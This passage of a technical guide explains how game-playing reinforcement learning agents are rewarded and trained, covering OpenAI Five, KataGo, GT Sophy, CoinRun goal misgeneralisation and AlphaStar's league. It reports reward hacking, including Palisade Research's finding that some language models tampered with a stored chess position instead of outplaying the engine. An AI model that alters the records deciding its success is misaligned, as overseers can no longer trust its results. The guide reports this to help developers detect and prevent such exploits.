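Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average and rᵢ is what hero i receives. If one hero earns 3 and its teammates earn nothing, the average is 0.6. At τ = 0.3, the hero receives 2.28 and each teammate 0.18. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.6. In small experiments, agents trained with no sharing (τ = 0) learned fastest at first, but those trained with τ = 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Early in training, an agent benefits from a reward that depends mainly on its own actions, because its teammates' luck and mistakes would otherwise obscure the effect of those actions. OpenAI expected full sharing to be best later, because the heroes win or lose as a team.

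### Rewarding only the win

Berner and colleagues also trained a small version of the agent on wins and losses alone. They extended its time horizon for rewards from 180 seconds to an hour so that the result could affect early decisions. This agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a scripted program that could beat beginners but not amateurs. It learned much more slowly than an agent with shaped reward, and it seemed weaker at the start of matches than near the end, where it had learned to coordinate fights. This may be because actions closer to the result are easier to credit.

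The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a win-only agent could reach that level, but it was too small to rule that out. The Generals.io agent topped its game's public ladder without a shaped reward. Whether a developer needs shaping probably depends on the game's length and the available computation.

Shaped reward can also miss real improvements, as it did with the 128 parameters that OpenAI Five played better without. They were left over from an abandoned experiment in which team spirit varied between games and the agent could observe its value. Random changes to these parameters always made the agent worse, so the developers were unlikely to find the improvement by trial and error.

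### Winning, or winning by more

Even a reward based only on the outcome involves a choice. A game of Go ends with a score, so a developer can reward the win alone or also the margin of victory.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading Go players in 2016 and 2017, was rewarded only for winning, so a half-point win counted as much as a fifty-point win. When it was ahead, it often played safe moves that gave up points, and some commentators took these for mistakes. In May 2017 it won its first game against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point.

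KataGo also gives some weight to the score. In outline, its search values an outcome as

U = ±1 + c · f(margin)

where the first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and f flattens out so that it always stays between −1 and 1. As long as c is below 1, any win is worth more than any loss. But KataGo may still accept a little more risk in return for a larger expected margin. Suppose one move wins 95% of the time by a narrow margin, and another wins 90% of the time by a wide one. The first term averages 0.90 for the safe move and 0.80 for the other, so KataGo prefers the riskier move only if the margin term makes up more than 0.10.

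Wu added the margin term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. A program that maximises only its chance of winning rates moves almost equally once it is almost certain to win or lose, so players can learn little from its choices in those positions. There is less reason to reward the margin in a tournament, where only wins count.

### Teaching a racing agent manners

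GT Sophy's developers wanted it to win but also to race fairly, which is much harder to express as a number. Wurman and colleagues found that rewarding progress along the track didn't even teach it to race. If an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, because this earned plenty of reward without risking a crash. So they added a passing reward proportional to the distance the agent gained on each nearby car, with an equal penalty for distance lost. Without that penalty, the agent could have earned reward repeatedly by dropping back and overtaking again.

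*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes two penalties that target particular tricks, one for cutting corners and one for using walls to change direction quickly. Both multiply how long the offence lasts by the car's speed, so a tenth of a second off the track at 50 metres per second gives a penalty of 5 before weighting. Removing the penalty for leaving the track made the agent slower as well as less careful, so a penalty of this kind can make an agent safer without slowing it down.

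Collisions were the hardest part of GT Sophy's reward to design. In human racing, stewards decide who was at fault, using rules that are ambiguous and depend heavily on context. The game's data showed only that two cars had touched. The developers tried to calculate blame from the situation, but as their model became more detailed, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. Perhaps the agents learned to cause the kinds of contact that the formula excused. For the final races, the developers penalised every collision regardless of fault and added extra penalties for those that stewards would probably consider unacceptable.

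To tell timid agents from aggressive ones, the researchers ran ten seven-lap races with four cars on each side. They measured the agents' team score and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough estimate of how many contacts might deserve a penalty. An aggressive agent has many such collisions. A timid agent has few, so it would look ideal on collision count alone, but it also scores poorly. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and those that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Removing parts of the collision penalty also made agents more aggressive, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

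The effect of a reward depends on the opponents. A human driver may brake slightly earlier for a corner than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only against copies of itself will run into the back of the human's car and be penalized for the collision. GT Sophy therefore trained against a mixture of earlier agents and the game's slower built-in drivers.

The agent also needed chances to earn the passing reward. A slingshot pass requires an opponent to be just ahead on a long straight, which may happen only a few times in a race, or never. A retired competitive driver helped the team choose the important situations on each track. At the Circuit de la Sarthe, the training mix had five versions of the full track, with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby, and three shorter scenarios for the starting grid, slipstream passing and the final chicane. Simple control programs kept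 some opponents to one side of the track, so the agent learned to pass on both sides. All the scenarios stayed in the mix throughout training.

Developers of later Gran Turismo agents handled the same trade-off in other ways. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) selects the checkpoint with the largest winning margin among those that spent less time in contact with other cars than a human champion did in their worst race. Developers who set a limit like this don't have to decide how many metres of lead a collision is worth. They can also block unwanted actions after the policy has chosen them, as Meta did by filtering the messages of its Diplomacy agent, CICERO.

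In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used AI models to design the reward. A language model wrote candidate reward functions from a text description of the task, and the system trained agents on the most promising ones. A second model used video and driving data to compare the agents in pairs, and a person commented on the best. The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy, although the experiments used one car on one track and all the human feedback came from one of the researchers.

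Part of their method would be useful to any developer. Before training on a candidate reward, the system checks how often the reward ranks pairs of recorded drives the same way the judge did. If P of D comparisons agree, the score is (2P − D)/D, so agreement on 80 out of 100 gives 0.6, and a random reward scores about 0. The check takes far less compute than a training run, but it can't reveal an exploit that no recorded drive contains.

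### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

A flawed reward can do more harm when the agent is more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by writing nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the Atari game River Raid. They trained agents on the flawed reward, called the *proxy*, and measured them on the *true reward*, which captured what the researchers wanted.

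In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of these their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. In one traffic simulation, for example, the true objective was to keep journey times short, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the cars they controlled onto the main road, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped those cars on the slip road permanently. This raised the average speed because the main road flowed freely, but it also raised the average journey time because some cars never arrived.

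Training length mattered as well as network size. In River Raid, when the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training at first improved both the proxy and the true reward, then made the true reward worse. With another proxy, which rewarded staying alive without shooting, larger networks did better on both measures. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on, so they survived without flying.

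A proxy reward can fail even when it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most cases, including several that went badly wrong. A correlation describes the situations an agent currently reaches, and it may not hold in the new ones that a better agent can reach. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but stops doing so as the model reaches unfamiliar situations.

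None of these agents trained by self-play, and Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so we can't infer from the five cases out of nine how often ordinary rewards fail. But the abrupt changes are a reason not to rely on small trial runs, since an agent may behave well at every size tested and still find the exploit at the next size up.

Language models have added another kind of reward exploit. OpenAI Five and KataGo can only make moves in the game, so they can exploit a bug only if some sequence of moves triggers it. An agent built on a language model may also be able to edit files and run commands. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models, when asked to beat a strong chess program, tampered with the stored position instead of outplaying their opponent. Rewarding the win more precisely wouldn't have helped, because the models had changed the record that determined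 who won. It is safer to keep the official position and the scoring program where the agent can't alter them, and to work out the result from the moves.

### Checking the reward against the objective

Since no reward is certain to be right, the developer should measure the true objective separately throughout training. For most games, that objective is the win rate against a fixed set of opponents under the released game's rules. Testing the agent against the latest copy of itself isn't enough, because it wins half of those games on average however strong it is. If the reward subtracts the enemy team's share, the total reward also averages zero in those games, so the developer should log the amounts before subtraction, with a separate curve for each reward item.

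The developer also needs enough games to distinguish a real change from luck. If two agents are about evenly matched, the standard error of a measured win rate is roughly 0.5/√n after n games. An improvement from 50% to 55%, like the one OpenAI found by accident, equals two standard errors after about 400 games. OpenAI played 750 games for each regular rating, which would usually be enough to detect an improvement of that size.

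How the two measures move suggests where to look first.

| Reward | Win rate | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Training is working | GT Sophy's early progress |
| Rises | Flat or falling | The agent may have found a reward exploit | The CoastRunners boat |
| Flat | Rises | The reward omits something useful | OpenAI Five's 128 parameters |
| Falls | Falls | Training itself may have a problem | The Divine Rapier |

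When the reward rises without the win rate, the developer should find out which reward item accounts for the rise and watch games in which the agent earned a lot of it. It also helps to compare the agent with an older checkpoint that people have already judged acceptable. Pan and colleagues tried to automate this comparison by measuring how differently a trusted agent and a new one would act in the same situations. Their detectors did fairly well on some tasks, in one case rating a bad agent more suspicious than a good one 89% of the time. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would give 50%, so they can't replace watching the games.

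After the developer changes the reward, the old and new reward totals are no longer comparable, so only a measure separate from the reward can show whether the change helped. The developer should use the same measure to choose which checkpoint to release. If the objective includes something like sportsmanship, people need to judge a sample of games from each serious candidate, ideally without knowing how much reward each one earned.

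## Choosing the situations the agent trains on

On 7 August 2017, OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 bot lost a game to a professional player called Pajkatt, who had bought a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains charges when enemies cast spells nearby, and its owner can spend them to heal. Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight, healed himself with the wand and other items, and won. According to OpenAI, the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against anyone with an early wand.

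The developers had approved a few dozen *item builds*, the sets of items a player buys, and Pajkatt's wasn't one of them. Self-play could have run for years without producing it. OpenAI added the build to the list and kept training. Later that week the bot beat two other top professionals 10–0 and 6–0, but the team had improved other parts of it too, so these wins don't show how much the new build helped. Adding the build may also be why the bot learned to attack from outside the enemy's vision, which is more useful when opponents carry a wand.

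OpenAI thought it could fix other weaknesses of this bot in a similar way. It didn't expect that to be enough for the full five-against-five game, where an agent has to cope with strange situations it has never seen.

The training distribution includes the starting positions, items, maps and rules, and how often each one comes up. A self-play agent can explore only the situations these allow.

### What OpenAI Five's training varied

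OpenAI Five used a script to buy its items. Left unchanged, the script would have given every copy of a hero the same items, so Berner and colleagues randomised them and several other parts of the game. They wanted this variety to help the agents discover difficult skills and escape mediocre habits, and to prepare them for human strategies that their own copies don't use.

| What varied | How it varied | Fault it addressed |
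|---|---|---|
| Starting statistics | Each hero's level, gold, armour, speed and so on started a little above or below normal | Presumably, openings that were all alike |
| Hero line-up | Each team got five random heroes from the pool | Agents that can handle only familiar teams |
| Items | The script swapped, added or removed items from the hero's standard build | Agents unprepared for other builds |
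| Roshan's health | Anywhere from zero to the full value | Agents that learn never to approach Roshan |
| Lane assignments | Each hero lost reward for leaving a random subset of the three lanes, the paths between the bases | Five heroes staying together in one lane |

The item changes could teach the agent that opponents with unfamiliar items are easy to beat, because OpenAI had designed the standard builds carefully and a team with random items was likely to be weaker. That might not hold against a good human player. But OpenAI Five did well against people who bought many different items, so this doesn't seem to have been a serious problem.

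Roshan never starts a real match with almost no health, but these unrealistic games gave early agents a fight they could win.

The lane assignments may have been unnecessary. Berner and colleagues compared training with and without them and found little benefit. Other changes to the agent may have already stopped the habit of moving as a group, or the comparison may have been too short for the habit to matter. A developer who adds a penalty to stop one habit should also train a small agent without the penalty, because it makes the reward depend on something other than winning.

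Adding heroes slowed early learning surprisingly little. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes. In a separate experiment, agents that trained with 80 heroes learned about 20% more slowly at first than those that trained with 17. A pool of 17 heroes allows 6,188 different teams of five, and a pool of 80 allows about 24 million, almost 4,000 times as many. Much of what the agents learned must therefore have applied to any team.

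This experiment may overstate the slowdown from a larger hero pool, because every test game used the same five heroes, which favoured agents trained on smaller pools. But it covered only early training, and the slowdown could get worse later. It also didn't measure how well the agents played the other 75 heroes, which would be the benefit of a larger pool.

### How many levels an agent needs

If an agent trains on too few situations, it can memorise them instead of learning to play. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on new levels.

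Agents that trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also improved the agents' scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because a large set includes levels of many difficulties, so the agent can learn a skill on an easy level and use it on a harder one.

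They also tried a fixed sequence of levels, in which the agent had to complete each level to reach the next and any failure ended the episode. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be learning to play. But when they were given levels in random order, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing general. A game with a fixed campaign or a single map carries the same risk.

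Larger networks also did better on new levels, and the smallest one almost completely failed to learn. A developer who adds variation and sees no progress may therefore need a larger network rather than less variation.

Other games may need more or fewer than ten thousand levels. Checking takes a modest amount of computing time for games this simple, with a standard training run lasting about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Even so, Cobbe and colleagues thought the full comparison took too much computation to repeat regularly, and recommended training on 500 levels for routine tests.

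### The coin at the end of the level

Even 100,000 training levels are not enough if they all share a feature. The standard example is CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of a level and a single coin at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

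In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, and the agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

The training levels differed in their obstacles and layout, but in all of them reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization* that their definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require the network to represent a goal.

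The CoinRun agents scored poorly even though their reward was correct, so a better reward would not have helped. The CoastRunners boat failed differently, by scoring highly on a flawed reward. Pajkatt's win showed a third kind of failure, in which the bot, normally skilled at judging fights, judged them badly in a situation it didn't know.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agents had learned instead of "get the coin". They made the wall at the end of the level passable, and the agents went straight through it all 114 times they reached it. This suggests that the agents had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall. The part of the network that estimates future reward had learned something else, since its estimate was highest just before the wall. A visible coin did not significantly change the estimate.

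A developer who looked only at the success rate could easily miss this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent collected 59.13% of the moved coins. A crude program that only moved right and sometimes jumped collected 55.50%, because the coin was so often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

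Making a small share of the training levels different from the rest helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), the agents missed it much less often. Adding more such levels helped further.

The variation also has to be wide enough. In a maze game, agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agents did better as the region grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

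When training games are short, two different goals can lead to the same behavior. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world where monsters chased it. The agent could also collect shields, which destroyed a monster on contact but earned no reward. In training games of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, so shields stayed useful. When the same agent played for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps didn't do this. Developers who cut matches short to save computation should therefore let some of them run to the end.

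Armstrong and colleagues propose a method for cases where the developer has examples of the new situations but no rewards for them. Their system used 50 levels with moved coins to produce two candidate goals, which amounted to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins. However, the method is proprietary, and the company that owns it tested it on only one game.

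### Random variation or hand-picked situations

Random variation takes little work to set up, because the developer chooses ranges and the computer generates situations from them. It can also produce combinations that nobody would have thought of. But it covers only what the developer decided to vary, and it may produce an important situation too rarely for the agent to learn from it.

The share of training levels that must distinguish the right goal from a wrong one depends on the game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze games in which most levels rewarded both goals equally. When levels were varied at random, agents learned the right goal in one game if about 1% of levels distinguished the two. The other two games required about 10%, compared with the roughly 2% that had worked well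 in CoinRun.

There is a threshold because training never finds exactly the best policy. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of levels distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average, so if α is 1%, its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training usually stops within 0.02 of the best possible reward, it can produce an agent that pursues either goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their proof shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal this way, but how likely that is depends on which goal is easier to learn.

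Developers can avoid the threshold if they pick situations by hand and set how often each one appears. GT Sophy's developers did this with slipstream passes, and KataGo's developers later did the same with positions from attacks that had beaten the program. But developers can only add situations they know about. For example, nobody at OpenAI had put an early wand on the list until Pajkatt bought one.

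Making a rare situation common in training can also distort the agent's play. Suppose an opening raises the win rate by 20 percentage points against opponents with an early wand and lowers it by 2 points against everyone else. If the agent can't tell whether its opponent has the wand, the opening is worth playing when more than one opponent in eleven has it. With wands in 20% of training games, the agent will learn to play the opening. If only 2% of real opponents buy a wand, the opening will then lower the agent's win rate by about 1.6 points. The distortion is smaller when the agent can tell the opponents apart, because it can learn a separate response to each kind.

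Situations that never occur in the real game carry the same risk and also take up training time. A few do little harm. Cobbe and colleagues don't guarantee that every Procgen level can be solved, though they believe more than 99% can. Using more of them needs a reason, such as the one OpenAI had for weakening Roshan.

In most games it makes sense for the developer to randomise everything that varies in the released game, including things that seem irrelevant to the objective, and then add specific situations when testing shows that the agent can't handle them. Each added situation leaves less training time for everything else. If each needs 2% of training games, fifty of them will take up all of training.

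### Letting a program choose the levels

One way to divide the time is *unsupervised environment design*, in which a "teacher" program chooses or generates training levels that focus on what the agent, or "student", still gets wrong. As the student improves, the teacher moves on to other levels.

The teacher needs a way to decide which levels are worth the time. If it simply chose those with the lowest scores, it would fill training with impossible levels. Many methods instead use *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the student's own. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) defines it as

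Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

where θ is the level, π is the student's policy, π* is the best policy for that level and U is the expected discounted reward. An impossible level has no regret, because even the best policy fails. Training then becomes a game in which the teacher tries to make regret as large as possible and the student tries to make it as small as possible. If they reach a Nash equilibrium, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the student can solve every level that has a solution. As with the theorems about self-play, real training may never get there.

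Also, in practice, nobody knows the best possible score in a complicated game. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common substitutes. One compares the student's performance with the highest score it has achieved on that level. The other measures how far the results exceeded the student's predictions.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) takes another approach, choosing levels by *learnability* instead of regret. If the student solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when the student succeeds half the time. Part of the case for this approach is a 2024 finding that the two regret substitutes correlate poorly with learnability, and that choosing levels by learnability often worked better.

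The measures disagree about an important kind of level. In this example, success scores 1 and failure scores 0.

| Level | Success rate | True regret | Best past score minus current average | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student always solves it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The student solves it half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| It has a solution, but the student has never found it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
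| It has no solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only true regret distinguishes the third level from the fourth. A CoinRun level in which the agent always runs past the coin would be of the third kind, so a teacher using either of the last two measures might discard the levels the agent needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

Two teachers chose training levels by regret. The first sometimes sampled new levels and estimated the student's regret on them, and otherwise trained the student on a store of the levels with the highest regret. The second also made random edits to the stored levels to get similar ones. In a game where a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner, both teachers produced agents that went for the cheese when it was elsewhere, even though this was the case in only 1% of the sampled levels.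 Plain random variation failed at that percentage.

The quality of the regret estimate made a large difference. When a separate algorithm calculated the best possible score exactly, the editing teacher prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three games, even when only one sampled level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When the teacher used the best past score instead, it did worse than plain random variation in a game about collecting keys to open chests. Chests were scarce in the levels that distinguished the goals, and agents rarely got a high score there by chance, so the teacher underestimated the best possible score.

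A teacher also can't select a level that is never generated. If the cheese is always in the corner and no edit can move it, levels with the cheese elsewhere never reach the store. Editing worked even when the original set had no such levels, but only if the edits could create them. So the developer still has to decide what can vary, although no longer how often. The reward must also be correct in unusual levels, because a teacher that searches for high regret could otherwise train the agent on the reward's mistakes. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends the method to choosing the task together with the level.

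These experiments trained one agent at a time in small mazes. In self-play, the best possible score depends on the opponent as well as the level, and it changes as the opponent learns. A developer can still roughly estimate this score by training a specialist on one type of situation and comparing it with the main agent against the same fixed opponent. If the specialist wins 70% of games that start with an early wand on the other side, and the main agent wins 45%, then the main agent is at least 25 points below the best possible win rate in those games. That situation deserves more training time than one in which the specialist does no better than the main agent.

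## Choosing opponents: past versions, leagues and exploiters

An agent that trains only against its latest copy learns to beat that copy. In some games it can do this forever without getting better, because each new strategy loses to one it has already abandoned. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls this loss of the ability to beat older versions *forgetting*. Developers therefore keep old versions as opponents, and some also train extra agents to look for weaknesses in the main one.

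### Going in circles

A rock-paper-scissors learner that starts with rock and always switches to the best response to its last version will play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Version 4 is therefore the same as version 1, even though each version beats the one before it in every game and a chart of that win rate would suggest steady progress.

The table compares it with a second learner that uses fictitious play, choosing the best response to the average of its own past moves. When two moves are equally good, it keeps its current one.

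| Round | Move when answering only the last version | Exploitability of that move | Fictitious play: rocks, papers, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Rock | 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | Rock | 1 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| 20 | Paper | 1 | 10, 4, 6 | 0.20 |
| 30 | Scissors | 1 | 10, 14, 6 | 0.13 |

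After round 4, for example, the record is one rock and three papers. Scissors beats the three papers and loses to the rock, so its average score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.50.

The second learner still repeats the same cycle, but it stays on each move for longer: one rock, three papers, six scissors, nine rocks. Each new move therefore changes the average less. Even in this tiny game, exploitability takes about 6,700 rounds to fall below 0.01.

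In fictitious play, only the average of the strategies used during training is guaranteed to become hard to exploit, so a developer who trains against past versions but releases only the newest network doesn't get that guarantee.

### How OpenAI Five chose its opponents

Berner and colleagues had OpenAI Five play 20% of its training games against past versions of itself. They did this because a narrow set of strategies may be enough to beat the agent's immediate predecessor, and the agent could then forget how to play against other opponents.

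Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ. The system picked it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ:

pᵢ = e^qᵢ / Σⱼ e^qⱼ

Every ten training iterations, the current agent joined the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If a past version beat the current agent, its score stayed the same. If it lost, the score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η/(Npᵢ)

Here N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01.

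In a pool of four versions with scores of 0, 0, −1 and −2, the values of e^q are 1, 1, 0.37 and 0.14. These add up to about 2.50, so the probabilities are roughly 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%. If the current agent beats the fourth version, that version's score falls by 0.01/(4 × 0.054) ≈ 0.046, to −2.046. A win against the first version would lower its score by only 0.01/(4 × 0.40) ≈ 0.006.

Dividing by pᵢ makes up for how rarely some versions play. If the agent beats version i with probability wᵢ, the expected fall in its score per game against the pool is

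pᵢ × wᵢ × η/(Npᵢ) = ηwᵢ/N

which depends on the win rate and not on how often the version comes up. Suppose two versions start with equal scores, and the agent always beats one but beats the other only half the time. After 200 games for every version in the pool, their scores will have fallen by about 2 and 1. The harder opponent will then appear e ≈ 2.7 times as often as the easier one.

The spread of scores also shows how fast the agent is improving. Early in training, the agent quickly surpassed its old versions and rarely played them. Later, as progress slowed, it played many more of them.

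One drawback is that scores never rise, so if the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version becomes common again only as the scores of other versions fall. A single win can also make a rare version much rarer. In a pool of 100, a version with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being drawn loses a full point when the agent beats it, which cuts its probability by almost two thirds.

### AlphaStar's league

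StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent that ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

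StarCraft units counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play didn't produce strong agents in this game, so it based its solution on how people practise. A player might ask a friend to try one particular strategy against them, and the friend can be useful without being good at anything else.

AlphaStar therefore trained in a *league* of 12 agents that regularly added frozen copies of themselves, called players, to a shared pool of opponents. Vinyals and colleagues gave the agents three roles.

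| Role | Opponents | When a copy joins the pool | Return to the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3, one per race) | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main exploiters and past main agents they can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiters (3) | Current main agents, or past versions of them if the current ones are too strong | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
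| League exploiters (6) | All past players | After beating every player in the pool in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | 25% of the time |

Only the main agents are meant for release. A main exploiter resembles the adversaries that researchers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, except that its target keeps learning and can fix the weaknesses the exploiter finds. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither kind of exploiter has to be hard to beat, and resetting an exploiter to the starting network gives it a chance to find a different strategy.

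The league chooses past players by *prioritised fictitious self-play*. If agent A beats player B with probability x, the chance of picking B is proportional to f(x). Main agents normally use f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as p increases. Main exploiters, and main agents that are struggling, use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. The learnability measure for training levels uses the same formula. With p = 2 and a pool of four players, the shares would be as follows.

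| Agent's win rate against the player | Equal shares | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

Weighting each opponent by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against it, matters most when the pool contains one specialist that always beats the agent. AlphaStar's league created almost 900 players. If the agent played them all equally often, such a specialist would appear in about 0.1% of games, and losing all of those games would barely lower the agent's average win rate. If the agent beat every other player 90% of the time, the weighting would give the specialist about 10% of games.

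Human games also strongly influenced what AlphaStar learned. Before the league began, Vinyals and colleagues trained a network for each race to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Every agent in the league started from one of these networks and received a penalty for moving away from it. In some games, main agents also got extra reward for following a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs units and buildings) sampled from human play.

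Without human data, an agent might never learn to use some units. For example, an agent that has learned to fight on the ground loses more often when it builds aircraft and uses them badly, so it abandons aircraft long before it could learn to use them well. Human data keeps the agent trying such strategies, but also ties it to styles that people already know.

### What each part contributed

To measure the effect of each part, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller versions on one map, with Protoss on both sides. One comparison changed only the opponents. The last column of the table shows the agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

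| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents that played only their current version were nearly as strong as the best ones, but they lost more than half their games against at least one earlier version, which barely showed in the rating. Developers who save checkpoints can run the same test by playing the newest agent against all of them and looking at the worst result as well as the average.

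Playing only against past versions produced a weaker agent than playing only against the current one. This may be because so many of the games against past versions were against opponents the agent could already beat.

Adding main exploiters to a league of main agents raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Under the Elo formula, a main agent trained in the full league would score about 84% against one trained without exploiters. With the same two additions, a measure of how well the whole league resisted exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

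Human data made an even larger difference. An agent trained without it reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" computer player. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty for moving away from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding the human build orders raised it to 1,540. So the league may have worked so well because its agents began with a wide range of human strategies. But these runs were much smaller than the final one, and more computation might have narrowed the gap.

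In the full league, the main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on. The Nash equilibrium over all players in the pool, calculated at different times, also gave little weight to old players. Both results suggest that the main agents were improving rather than cycling through the same strategies, but the results cover only strategies that agents in the league had found.

### The game MaNa won

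A weakness can go unnoticed, as it did in an earlier AlphaStar league. In December 2018, agents from that league beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's best professionals, 5-0. MaNa then won an exhibition game against a newer version. DeepMind announced all of these results in January 2019.

According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), the new version of AlphaStar relied on large numbers of one unit, the Stalker. The professional player MaNa scouted carefully and beat it with an army of Immortals. DeepMind had internally rated camera-controlled agents like this one well above him.

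The earlier league also gave some agents the goal of beating one particular competitor, but its new agents branched off from existing ones. Exploiters in the later league often restarted from the imitation network. Opponents in the earlier league never exploited the agent's reliance on Stalkers, perhaps because branching produced less variety.

Other explanations are possible. The new version had to move a camera around the map as people do, while the agents that won in December could see everything visible to their side at once. It had also trained for only seven days. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that MaNa exploited the agent's obvious failure to manage its units, but attributes the loss mainly to the camera and the short training. We can't estimate from one game how often MaNa would have won.

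### Policy-space response oracles

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues described *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a general algorithm that includes several of these methods as special cases. It starts with a small population of policies, plays them against each other, and uses the table of results to calculate a mixture of the policies. It then trains a new policy to beat that mixture, which is called a best response. The "oracle" is whatever method is used for this training. The new policy joins the population, and the process repeats.

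The developer decides how to calculate the mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the endless cycle from rock-paper-scissors, and equal weights give a form of fictitious play. PSRO can also use the Nash equilibrium of the current table:

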